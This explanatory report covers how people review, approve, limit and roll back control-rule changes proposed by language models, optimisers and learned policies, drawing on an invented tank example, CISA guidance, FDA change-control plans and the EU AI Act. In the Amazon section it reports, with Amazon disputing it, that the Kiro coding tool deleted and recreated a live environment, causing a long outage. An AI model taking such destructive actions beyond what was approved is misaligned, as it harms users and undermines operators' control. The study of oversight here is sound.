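# Human Review and Rollback of Machine-Generated Changes to Automated Control Rules

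## What a machine-generated rule change is

A control rule is an instruction that an automated system follows when it acts. It might set the level at which a valve closes, the largest order a trading program may send, or the formula that turns a glucose reading into an insulin dose. In a factory or power station, the rules are part of the operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Many of them run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its sensors, works through its program and sets its outputs, typically between one and ten times a second. Engineers still write most of these rules by hand. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this work can occupy ten control engineers for more than a year at a mid-sized production plant.

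A machine-generated change is a new or altered control rule produced by a learned model or an optimiser (a program that searches for the settings with the best score on some measure) instead of by a person. Organisations that run hazardous or regulated systems already have a documented procedure for altering rules, called management of change, in which someone assesses, authorises and records each alteration. That procedure developed around the changes people wrote and the pace at which they wrote them. Machines can propose changes daily or hourly, and the open question is whether such a change may take effect before a person has reviewed it.

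### Actions, parameters and logic

In an invented example, liquid enters a tank through motorised valves, and the control rule starts closing them when the level reaches 90%. At full inflow the level rises 0.5 percentage points a second, and the valves take 12 seconds to close. On the cautious assumption that liquid keeps entering at the full rate until the valves are shut, the level rises another 0.5 × 12 = 6 points and peaks at 96%. A model trained on the tank's records proposes starting to close the valves at 95% instead, to gain capacity. The peak would then be 95 + 6 = 101%, and the tank would overflow.

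The highest closing level that avoids an overflow at full inflow is therefore 94%, which leaves no margin. At a lower inflow of 0.2 points a second, closing at 95% gives a peak of 97.4%. If the records come mostly from quiet weeks, the proposal will look safe when checked against nearly all of them.

People often confuse three events in a system like this: an automated action, a change of parameter and a change of logic. When the valves close at 90%, the system performs an automated action under a fixed rule. This happens at every filling, and no one expects to approve it. Moving the closing level from 90% to 95% is a change of parameter, because it changes only one number in the program. A change of logic alters the program itself. The model might propose closing at 95% when the inflow is slow and at 90% when it is fast. That rule could be safer than a fixed 95%, but it adds a new way to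 fail because it depends on a flow meter that the old rule didn't use.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, makes the same distinction, with separate entries for *Modify Parameter* (2020) and *Modify Program*. Its example of a parameter is the number of seconds for which a program runs a motor. The catalogue also shows that parameter changes can be harmful. In one of its examples, the Stuxnet malware sent industrial drives new values for the maximum frequency, and so for the speed at which a motor runs.

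Machines seem to handle parameters more reliably than logic. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) gave a general-purpose language model three editing jobs on programs for industrial robot arms, using code from a German-language manufacturer's past projects. The model changed arguments such as a velocity correctly in about 99% of cases. Its success rate was about 91% for inserting a new instruction, when allowed several attempts, and between 77% and 83% for reversing a whole movement routine. The routines were simple and the researchers' own rule-based checker marked the results, so the ordering matters more than the exact figures. An engineer can also set a permitted range for a parameter beforehand, such as "never above 94%" as a bare minimum for the tank, while a rewritten program has no equally obvious limit.

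### Four sources of change

Language models can write control logic. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, connected one to the PLC of a demonstration sorting machine, which moves coloured metal discs along a conveyor belt and into boxes. The engineer types a request in a chat window, for example a red disc, then a red one with an insert, then a chrome one, and the model writes the program. The system has four levels of access: advice, code, compilation and deployment. The engineer starts the compilation and must explicitly confirm deployment to the machine. In the trial, the model needed more than the list of signals and labels, so the researchers also had to explain where the magazines stood and which way the belt ran. A program can compile without error and still be wrong for the machine, and Kersting and Benndorf accept that only tests with the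 hardware or review by an expert would show that it works.

Optimisers mostly propose settings. Google Research's *Green Light* models traffic at city junctions from Google Maps driving data and recommends new timings for the lights, such as a few more seconds of green on one approach. Google Research says it covers over 100 cities. One of them is Boston, where the City's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that more than 100 junctions have been retimed or coordinated. Optimisers also tune industrial controllers. In *Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026), an optimiser tuned the controller of an electric drive in 30 trials and cut one measure of accumulated tracking error by about 30% compared with experienced technicians' settings. The technicians' settings overshot the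 target less. Which tuning is better depends on what the drive is for, and the optimiser accounts for that only through the measures it was given.

The source of a change does not determine whether it alters numbers or control structure. Language models can also propose numbers alone. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) uses them to suggest the gains of a standard feedback controller, with final success rates of 75–89% on one set of 100 simulated test cases and 77–79% on another. The paper advises against applying such gains in industry without verification. A single workflow can produce both kinds of change. In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (2026), Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues had a language model decide which valve or heater should control which measurement in a simulated gas preheater,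 then had an optimiser tune the result.

Retraining changes a rule without anyone editing a program. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a learned policy, a function from sensor readings to actions, that ran the chilled-water plants at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the policy chose twelve values, including on-off commands and temperature setpoints (targets for the plant's own controllers). Each day the system retrained the underlying model on all the data so far and produced a new policy. The two sites used about 9% and 13% less energy under the policy than under the conventional rules, which ran on alternate days. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats this work as only two field experiments, which are not evidence of a lasting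 rollout.

The cooling trials also show that whether something is an "action" or a "rule" depends on which part of the system is being considered. A new water temperature target is a new rule for a chiller, but only part of one of the policy's 288 daily decisions. Someone approving each set of values would have to sign every five minutes, day and night, while someone approving each policy would sign once a day. A requirement that a person approve "every change" therefore needs to specify whether a change means a new set of values or a new policy.

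A model that is retrained periodically keeps the same parameters between retrainings, so a reviewer has a finished version to examine. Under continuous learning, the parameters change as data come in, and there may be no such version. *Continual Learning at the Edge* (2025) describes a continuously learning system at Quescrem, a cheese factory. When its model predicts a defect, an optimiser searches for production settings that the model predicts will correct the hardness of the cheese, and suggests them. A reviewer there would have to track both the suggested settings and the changing model used to find them.

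The boundary between the two depends partly on pace. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (de Menezes Rebello et al., 2026) describes a gas-separation process in which retraining starts during operation and a new operating point follows. In one scenario, the feed step of the cycle fell from 191 seconds to 132 after the composition of the feed gas changed.

### The life of a change

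Whatever its source, a change passes through up to six steps, and a person can stand at any of them.

| Step | In the tank example | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The model suggests 95% in place of 90% | Request the change, or discard it |
| Validation | A test works out the peak at full inflow | Choose the tests and read the results |
| Approval | The new level gains permission to take effect | Accept or refuse it, or accept a whole class of changes beforehand |
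| Release | The controller starts to use 95% | Hold it back, or try it on one tank of several |
| Monitoring | Sensors record each peak | Watch, and judge whether a peak of 99% is acceptable |
| Reversal | The controller returns to 90% | Order the return, or shut the inflow by hand |

Validation means gathering evidence that the changed rule does what is needed in the conditions where it will run. The evidence may come from simulation, from formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program or model satisfies a stated property), or from shadow mode, in which the new rule runs on live data without controlling anything and engineers compare it with the current rule. The change can also be released in stages, first to a small part of the system, called the canary, and then more widely only if nothing goes wrong.

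Reversal can mean rollback or moving to a safe state. Rollback returns the system to an earlier rule known to work. A safe state is a condition that prevents harm whether or not the earlier rule is restored, such as the tank with its inflow shut. Neither rollback nor a safe state recovers liquid that has already spilled.

Green Light is a publicly documented example of the whole sequence. The city's engineers see each recommendation on a dashboard, together with the traffic trends behind it, and accept or reject it. If they accept, they enter the new timing with the city's own tools, in as little as five minutes, and a few weeks later the dashboard shows an analysis of the effect. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that Seattle put one junction back to its old timing because the change had brought no net benefit. In Manchester, it reports, engineers often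 ignored the recommendations because they had set many lights on purpose to favour buses or to keep commuters out of residential streets. The engineers recognised this conflict because they knew the purpose of the existing timings. Testing against Green Light's own aim, fewer stops for cars, would not have exposed it.

A runtime guard is a further protection outside the sequence. It is a fixed, independent check that blocks or replaces any action outside set limits, regardless of the current rule. In the cooling trials of Luo and colleagues, the building management system checked each action for safety and could modify it before it reached the equipment. If a guard on the tank began to close the valves at 93%, it would hold the peak to 99% even with the faulty 95% rule in force.

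### What "human review" can mean

Human review can happen at several steps, so two organisations can both claim it and mean quite different arrangements. Under prior approval, a named person must accept a particular change before it takes effect, as when the engineer confirms a deployment to the sorting machine or the traffic engineer accepts a new timing.

A person may instead approve the procedure, so that a pre-authorised change takes effect without its own approval because someone has already approved its type, limits and tests. The US Food and Drug Administration has a mechanism of this kind for medical products, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The cooling trials were similar in that people set the constraints and safety checks, and the daily retraining ran within them.

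In the third arrangement, people monitor changes after they take effect. Google's data centres moved towards this within two years. From 2016, a learned system recommended cooling settings and managers decided whether to apply them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* reports that by 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly while operators supervised it.

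Government guidance treats direct control by AI as riskier than advice from it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, advises operators to put recommendations from passive systems through their existing change management. It urges caution with active systems, which influence control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates control logic, the agencies want safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to trigger human involvement.

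In the invented tank, with the 95% rule in force at full inflow, the level rises from 95% to the brim in ten seconds, but the valves take twelve seconds to close. An operator who watches the screen and reacts the instant the valves start to move can therefore prevent a second overflow but not the first.

There are three main views on what review a change needs before it takes effect. The strictest is that a named person must approve every change. A second is that a person approves limits and tests in advance, and any change that stays within the limits and passes the tests may take effect without further approval. The most permissive is that automated tests before release and quick reversal after it can replace approval.

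## The case for a person approving every change

The strict view is that no machine-generated change should take effect until a named person has approved that change. The argument for it has four premises. Some changes cause harm that no one can undo, so the check has to come before release. Automated tests cover only the conditions someone thought to test. A person who works at the site knows facts the model lacks, and can catch some of the faults the tests miss. Finally, when a change causes harm, someone has to answer for the decision to make it.

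These premises alone support reviewing only dangerous changes. The case for reviewing *every* change also depends on the claim that nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are dangerous. In the invented tank example, raising the closing level from 90% to 95% changes one number by five points. A policy that exempted "small setpoint changes" from review would have allowed this change, and the tank would have overflowed. Anyone who wants to exempt some changes therefore has to show that their method reliably separates safe changes from dangerous ones.

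### Four premises and the objections to them

A check before release can prevent the tank's first overflow, which neither rollback nor an operator watching the screen can do. But waiting for approval can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose new pumps double the tank's full inflow to one point a second. The old rule closes the valves at 90%, so the level peaks at 90 + 12 = 102%. A model proposes closing them at 85%, which would give a peak of 97%, but the proposal arrives on Friday evening and the approver is away until Monday. If the tank overflows on Saturday, the delay is part of the cause.

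A defender of the strict view can reply that the operator should shut the inflow at once and let the new level wait. That works well for a tank that can stand idle but poorly for an insulin pump, which has no equally harmless way to stop. Critics also point to runtime guards, but the guard that starts to close the tank's valves at 93% was safe only at the original inflow. With the new pumps, it would allow a peak of 105%. A guard is a rule based on assumptions about the site, and someone has to notice when those assumptions stop being true.

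Tests have a similar weakness. A test built from the tank's mostly uneventful records would miss the overflow. CISA and its partner agencies warn that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in industrial data. But reviewers, too, can consider only the conditions that occur to them, and a written test runs the same way every time. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, argues in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* that people are inconsistent and that having one in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard".

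A reviewer can ask a question that no existing test covers, such as what happens to a tank at full inflow. Engineers can then write a test that answers it and run that test on every later change. Review for this purpose is therefore most valuable for the first change of a given kind and less valuable for later ones.

The reviewer's clearest advantage is knowledge of the site. Kersting and Benndorf had to tell their model where the disc magazines stood, and Manchester's traffic engineers knew which lights they had set to favour buses. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, says in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* that human operators act with an understanding of the overall environment, while an AI uses whatever resources it can reach to achieve its goal.

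Writing such knowledge down and giving it to the model, as Kersting and Benndorf did, doesn't capture facts that change faster than anyone records them. Suppose the tank's valves have begun to stick and now take 16 seconds to close, and only the fitter who works on them knows. A closing level of 94%, the highest safe value on paper, would then give a peak of 94 + 8 = 102%, so the fitter would refuse it. A manager at head office who reads the same records as the model would probably accept it. The premise therefore supports approval by someone close to the equipment, but gives no reason to prefer a more senior person further away.

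The remaining argument concerns responsibility. An optimiser cannot be questioned at an inquiry or lose a licence, and the agencies state in their guidance that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of the process. Having to sign also gives a person a reason to look carefully. But someone who signs forty changes in a morning can be blamed for all of them without having really decided on any.

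Responsibility does not require a signature for each change either. The engineer who approved a set of limits and the manager who put the model into service can both answer for what happens within those limits, if records show what the model did. The agencies recommend such records, with logs that distinguish the AI from human users and other machines. This premise gives the least support of the four to approving every change, because it requires only that a named person answer for each change.

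### The joint guidance of December 2025

The joint guidance on AI in operational technology comes close to the strict view for some systems but not for others. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, two other US agencies, and the cyber security authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under its disclaimer, every action in it is voluntary, and existing legal duties, including any statutory duty to manage changes, are unchanged.

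The agencies advise putting passive systems' recommendations through existing change management. A model's proposal to close the tank's valves at 95% would then go on the same form as an engineer's proposal and need the same hazard check and signature. This amounts to prior approval if the existing process requires a signature for that kind of change, but if staff can adjust setpoints on their own judgement, the model's proposals would be reviewed just as lightly.

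The wording is looser where AI is "actively updating control logic". There the agencies ask for points at which a person can intervene. Unlike an approval, such a point may come after the new logic is already running. In the tank, an alarm at 93% would fit the wording. At full inflow the level takes 14 seconds to rise from 93% to the brim, and the valves need 12 of those seconds to close, which leaves the operator two seconds to notice the alarm and act. A pause before the controller loads the new level would arguably fit too, and would give the operator as long as the assessment takes. The agencies leave the choice to the operator of the plant, but elsewhere in the document they advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, which favours the pause.

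The agencies are firmer about language models. They write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible but false answers. This does not rule out having a language model draft a control program that an engineer then assesses, but it does count against using a second model to approve the safety of the draft.

The agencies recommend safeguards in addition to human involvement. They advise operators to test an AI system first on equipment set aside for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, before using it in production. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the process by hand. This matters for the strict view because a reviewer who no longer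 runs the process gradually loses the site knowledge that justified having a reviewer.

All this is expert judgement. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed to the document, but it contains no measurements of how often human intervention has prevented harm.

### Two designs in which nothing happens without an engineer

Kersting and Benndorf, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, built prior approval into their programming assistant. It has four levels of access, and at the highest the engineer must confirm deployment. The lower levels also leave the initiative to the engineer. The assistant uses no tools when it gives advice, displays code only on request, and lists any errors when the engineer starts the compilation.

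According to Kersting and Benndorf, *Spec2Control*, the system for writing plant control logic by Koziolek and colleagues, works through a batch of logic and requests the engineer's input at steps where its confidence is low. This saves the engineer's time, but it protects the plant only if the system's confidence is low when it makes a mistake, because the engineer won't review the steps where its confidence is high. With the Fraunhofer ladder, the engineer decides at each level, however confident the model is.

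The evidence for the ladder is thin. Kersting and Benndorf demonstrated it on one sorting machine with one make of controller, and a quantitative evaluation is still only planned. They also note that existing research on control programming does not measure cognitive load or the causes of the errors that engineers correct in conversation with such tools. The demonstration shows that engineers can build and use such a ladder, but not how many bad programs the confirmation step would stop.

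In Google's Green Light, the model is further removed from the equipment because the city's engineers enter each accepted timing themselves. If they do nothing, the old timing stays in force. The Fraunhofer assistant has the same default. This matters because in some other approval schemes a change takes effect unless someone objects within, say, an hour, even if the reviewer was just busy or absent.

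Green Light also has advantages that many control systems lack. A late retiming means some extra waiting at red lights, and engineers can enter a new one in minutes. Human approval of each change would be impractical for the cooling policy of Luo and colleagues, which sets new values every five minutes.

### The Amazon dispute

Amazon's outages between December 2025 and March 2026 led to a public dispute about whether changes made with AI need a second person's approval. The outages involved cloud and retail software, not physical equipment.

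In mid-December, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times article reposted by SoylentNews (2026). The outage began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and Kiro deleted and recreated the environment. The newspaper's earlier report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that the tools had the same permissions as their operators and that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, although they normally would.

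Amazon blamed the outage on user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and called the claim of a second AWS event entirely false. It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

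In early March Amazon's shopping site had several outages, one lasting nearly six hours. The Financial Times article on SoylentNews quotes an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among their features. It also says Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that Amazon already had ordinary code review, so only the approval step specifically for AI output would be new. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of a meeting document, and only the first mentioned AI-assisted changes.

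Amazon rejected most of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI were false. It repeated the denial to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*, saying that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

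Amazon's and the newspapers' accounts of approval may be partly compatible. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes the reset as applying to critical code changes generally. Such a rule adds human review without singling out AI, so Amazon could adopt it and still truthfully deny having an AI-specific rule. The two sides would still disagree about the reported senior sign-off and how far AI contributed to the outages. Amazon has an interest in defending tools it sells, and the newspapers relied on internal documents that outsiders cannot check.

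Another argument is that such rules should depend on the system at risk instead of on who or what wrote the change. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that the bar for AI code is the human error rate. By that standard, an extra approval step for AI is justified only if there is evidence that its changes fail more often or do more damage when they fail. Mueller does say that errors could spread more widely if the big cloud companies all use the same AI coding platform.

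The undisputed facts count both for and against the strict view. After the December outage, Amazon chose review by a second person as one of its remedies, even though it denied that AI was the cause. In the March incident that Amazon acknowledges, a person already had to decide whether to follow the AI's advice, and followed it. The advice came from outdated notes in the company's wiki, so a second engineer who checked it against the same wiki would have agreed. An approver needs a source of information that the model did not use.

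### What a meaningful approval needs

An approver needs to see the exact difference between the new rule and the one in force. For the tank, that is 95% instead of 90%, with nothing else changed. Approving the request to "gain capacity" is not enough. As CISA and its partners explain, engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same request can produce a different program the next time. The approval should apply to one stored version and lapse if that version changes.

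When a learned policy changes, an approver can learn almost nothing from a list of altered parameters, because retraining can shift all of them slightly. Engineers can provide a more useful comparison by running the old and new policies on the same sensor readings and listing the situations in which they act differently, with the largest differences first. Tools that try to explain a model's reasoning may also help, but the agencies consider it an open question whether these tools are adequate for OT.

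The approver also needs a hazard assessment that covers what could go wrong, how bad it would be, and what would prevent it. For the tank, it would include the overflow at full inflow, with the calculated peak of 101%. The assessment should cover everything that happens at release, not only the new program. In Kersting and Benndorf's published example, the engineer who deploys the new program also chooses to clear values stored in the controller. Putting the old program back would not by itself restore those values.

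Test results should show which conditions the engineers tested and which they left out. In the same example, the engineer deploys the program after learning that it has compiled. That may be enough for a machine that sorts discs, but not for a hazardous plant. Useful test results for the tank would include the peak at each inflow rate tested and a note that nobody had tested slow valves.

None of this helps if the approver cannot refuse a change. Refusal depends partly on the system, which has to block any change that lacks approval. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer in the December outage had broader permissions than expected. AWS recommends that users of AI coding agents set up their code repositories so that nothing enters a protected branch without a person's approval. Refusal also depends on the organisation. If an operator who refuses the 95% level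 has to justify the lost capacity to the production manager, while one who accepts it only has to click a button, most proposals will go through.

Finally, the time an approver needs grows with the number of proposals. If a model proposed a new closing level every day for each of 40 tanks, and each took 15 minutes to assess, the reviews would take ten hours a day. Better models do not necessarily make each review quicker. Kersting and Benndorf cite a result for *Spec2Control* in which 98.6% of the connections in the generated logic were correct. About one connection in seventy was therefore wrong, and a reviewer would still have to check all seventy to find it. If a plant has more proposals than its approver can assess, it needs more reviewers or fewer proposals, or the approver will start signing changes without reading them.

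## The case for approving limits in advance

When a model proposes more changes than an approver can read, one remedy is to have a person approve limits in advance. The person reviews, once, the permitted range of a rule, the tests that each new version has to pass, and the procedure for putting a version into service. A change that stays in the range, passes the tests and follows the procedure may then take effect without separate approval. Any other change goes back to a person.

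For the hypothetical tank, engineers might allow a closing level between 85% and 92%, provided the calculated peak at full inflow is no higher than 98%. A proposed level of 91% could then take effect overnight. The proposed level of 95% would fail both conditions, so the old rule would stay in force until someone had reviewed the proposal.

Approving limits in advance gives people more time for the decision that matters. An engineer who has fifteen minutes for each daily proposal could instead spend a week on the limits, including time to measure how fast the valves really close. Advance approval also fixes the pass mark before anyone knows the result, so a production manager will find it harder to argue for lowering it when an attractive proposal narrowly fails.

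One review can replace many for only some kinds of rule. The tank's peak level rises steadily with the closing level, so an engineer who has checked 92% for overflow has in effect checked every lower level too. A rewritten program, or a retrained model whose parameters have all shifted slightly, has no such worst case to check. For these kinds of rule, the limits have to apply to measured performance, and the tests have to run on every new version.

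The strict view relies on the claim that nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are dangerous. Defenders of limits can accept this for changes in general but deny it for narrow classes of change whose effects someone has worked out.

### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed scheme of this kind. A medical device company must generally submit a new application to the agency before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which removes this requirement for changes consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) the agency has already approved or cleared. In a January 2025 webinar, FDA officials stressed that the section covers all types of devices, with or without AI, and that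 a plan is optional.

The FDA's advice for AI is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the December 2024 edition that August. Unlike the statute, the advice does not bind companies. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that it covers the three main routes to market: premarket approval, the 510(k) route for devices shown to be substantially equivalent to an existing one, and the De Novo route for new types of device. On each route, the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The three recommended parts of a plan are the same in both editions.

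The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance expected afterwards. The December 2024 edition recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include better accuracy from retraining on new data of the same kind, compatibility with another make of scanner, and improved performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The device's intended use has to stay the same. The description also says how often updates are expected, which can range from once a year or less to continuously.

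The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and carry out the update for each change. The company keeps the test data away from the people developing the model and sets the acceptance criteria beforehand. If a new version fails them, the company records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again only if an analysis traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, because repeated testing gives a poor version more chances to pass by luck. A poor version with a 5% chance of passing any one independent test has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

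The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change by comparing the changed device with the unmodified one. It also has to cover how the changes interact and their combined effect. In the tank example, suppose the plan lets the closing level rise to 92% and also lets the valves close in 16 seconds instead of 12, to reduce stress on the pipes. Either change alone gives a peak of 98%, but both together give 92 + 8 = 100%, which leaves no margin.

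### Automatic and local changes

A plan must state whether changes will be manual or automatic. A manual change involves human input, action, review or decision at some step. Software implements an automatic change by itself, and the FDA counts continuous learning as automatic. The plan must also state whether changes will be global, with the same update for every device on the market, or local, with different updates for particular hospitals or patients. For local changes, it must describe the conditions that justify a difference.

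Whether updates are global or local, and manual or automatic, largely determines how much is left for a person to examine. A global, manual update produces one new version, which the company's staff can study before releasing it. Local, automatic updates at 500 hospitals could produce 500 versions that no one has seen. If one hospital reports a fault, the company must first find out which version the hospital was running.

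The FDA accepts plans for automatic changes in principle, and its officials confirmed in the webinar that the guidance covers continuously learning devices. The agency notes their extra complexity and suggests that companies "clearly establish boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates", which it says may help its review. It also encourages companies to discuss automatic updates with its reviewers before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* rightly warns that an authorised plan "is not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

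China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), is stricter. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the NMPA does not allow a device to learn while in use, so the same input must always give the same result. The company can still retrain the model and release a new version. If retraining on new data makes no statistically significant difference to performance, the company may handle the change within its own quality system, but a change of algorithm normally goes to the regulator.

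### What falls inside a plan

The FDA illustrates the boundary with a hypothetical imaging system sold with an imaging drug. The software analyses images as they arrive and highlights possible cancerous lesions. The plan allows retraining to make detection faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of true lesions the software finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it leaves unmarked) both stay at or above a stated level.

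In the first scenario, the company retrains the model on data it has collected according to the protocol. The new version processes images 20% faster, and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's. The company can release it without a new application. In the second scenario, the company wants the system to work with a different dose of the drug. The plan does not cover this change, which could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the company has to apply again.

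The plan's limit applied to accuracy, and the 20% gain was a result. The plan would have allowed a 60% gain with the same accuracy, but not a 1% gain that reduced sensitivity too much. A new dose raises a different problem because it might change how lesions look in the images, and tests designed around the original dose would not detect that change.

Even an improvement can fall outside a plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that detects when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new model can predict instability before it begins. The company cannot advertise this ability under its plan because the protocol contained no method for testing predictions. Doctors would also use a prediction differently from an alarm, and a false prediction could lead them to treat a stable patient.

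A change on the plan's list can still break the plan if the company does not follow the agreed method. In an FDA example, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The company retrains the software but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application.

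The agency calls this a deviation, which generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law. The FDA can then seek to have the device seized or seek a court order against the company. A company can't avoid this by rewriting the plan afterwards, because changes to a plan generally need authorisation too. These consequences give companies a reason to stay within their limits, but also to write looser limits at the start.

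### Who still reviews a conforming change

An authorised plan frees the company from a further submission to the FDA, but the company must still review changes itself. When the FDA wrote the December 2024 edition, its quality rules required manufacturers to review and approve changes to a device's design and production, and to document those approvals. New quality rules that took effect on 2 February 2026 incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device manufacturers, which also requires a company to review and approve design changes before implementing them.

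A regulator can therefore pre-authorise a manual change under a PCCP, but the change may still need prior approval inside the company. In the imaging example, the FDA would not see the faster model before release, but someone at the company would have to sign off on it. For most manual changes, PCCPs are not proof that regulators accept machine-generated changes without human review.

Automatic changes are harder to fit into such a system. If the software updates itself at night, the company can approve the procedure and examine a sample of results, but nobody can approve that night's version before it runs. The guidance leaves the details to discussions between each company and the agency.

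Hospitals may also have a say. The guidance suggests that companies consider whether users will be able to read the new labelling before an update, or opt out of the update. A hospital that has built its procedures around the old version's alarms has good reason to want that choice. But if many hospitals refuse updates, the company has to support several versions at once.

The guidance is less strict about reversing an update. An appendix to the December 2024 edition lists many questions for companies to consider, including whether there will be criteria or a plan to return devices to a previous version, "if applicable". The guidance does not require a tested rollback for authorisation, so a company could have an acceptable plan without one if it had another adequate response to unexpected problems. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* goes further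 for AI devices, recommending staged release where appropriate, together with stopping or rollback rules that the company defines beforehand.

Approving limits in advance, instead of approving each version, removes a reviewer's chance to stop a bad version before release. The organisation then depends more on noticing problems afterwards and responding to them.

### How companies have used the plans

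Few companies have taken up the option. In a research letter, Patryk Dabek and colleagues searched FDA databases for AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43 of 794, or 5.4%, had a plan (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The FDA authorised the first device with a plan in the third quarter of 2023.

Use of these plans may be growing. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics counts 12 plans among 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, or about 14%. The figure covers only one quarter, and Innolitics sells help with such applications. None of these counts separates automatic from manual updates, so they do not show how many devices may change themselves in use.

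Dabek and colleagues also looked for four elements in each plan: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. They found all four reported in 72% of cases. Some of the missing elements may have been in confidential documents, but a hospital cannot rely on a limit it cannot read. The researchers call the low uptake a missed opportunity for better devices and attribute it to as yet unidentified barriers. Their count does not show whether devices with plans perform better or harm fewer patients.

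One plausible barrier is that a plan can cover only what its writers foresee. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* pointed out, while the guidance was still a draft, that companies may not know when they apply which changes they will need. It suggested that they might therefore write broader, less specific plans or none at all. The FDA's insistence on a few specific, testable changes limits how broad a plan can be, but probably encourages companies not to write one.

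At least one company has updated a diagnostic model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the update to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity. The company kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients. Fibresolve uses a frozen model, so the update is evidence that a plan can work for separate, tested versions, but it provides little evidence about devices that learn continuously.

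### The parallel in EU law

The European Union's AI Act reaches a similar result through its definition of "substantial modification". A provider of a high-risk AI system must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before placing it on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

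Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. For example, "the closing level may change with experience" and "the closing level may move between 85% and 92%" both describe a change in advance, but only the second would let an assessor work out the highest peak.

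It also matters who assesses the limits. The FDA reviews every PCCP itself. Under the AI Act, an outside body assesses some systems, including many medical devices, but providers of most other high-risk systems assess their own. In those cases, the company that wants to make the changes also approves their limits. It remains answerable to the authorities afterwards, but the limits can take effect without independent review.

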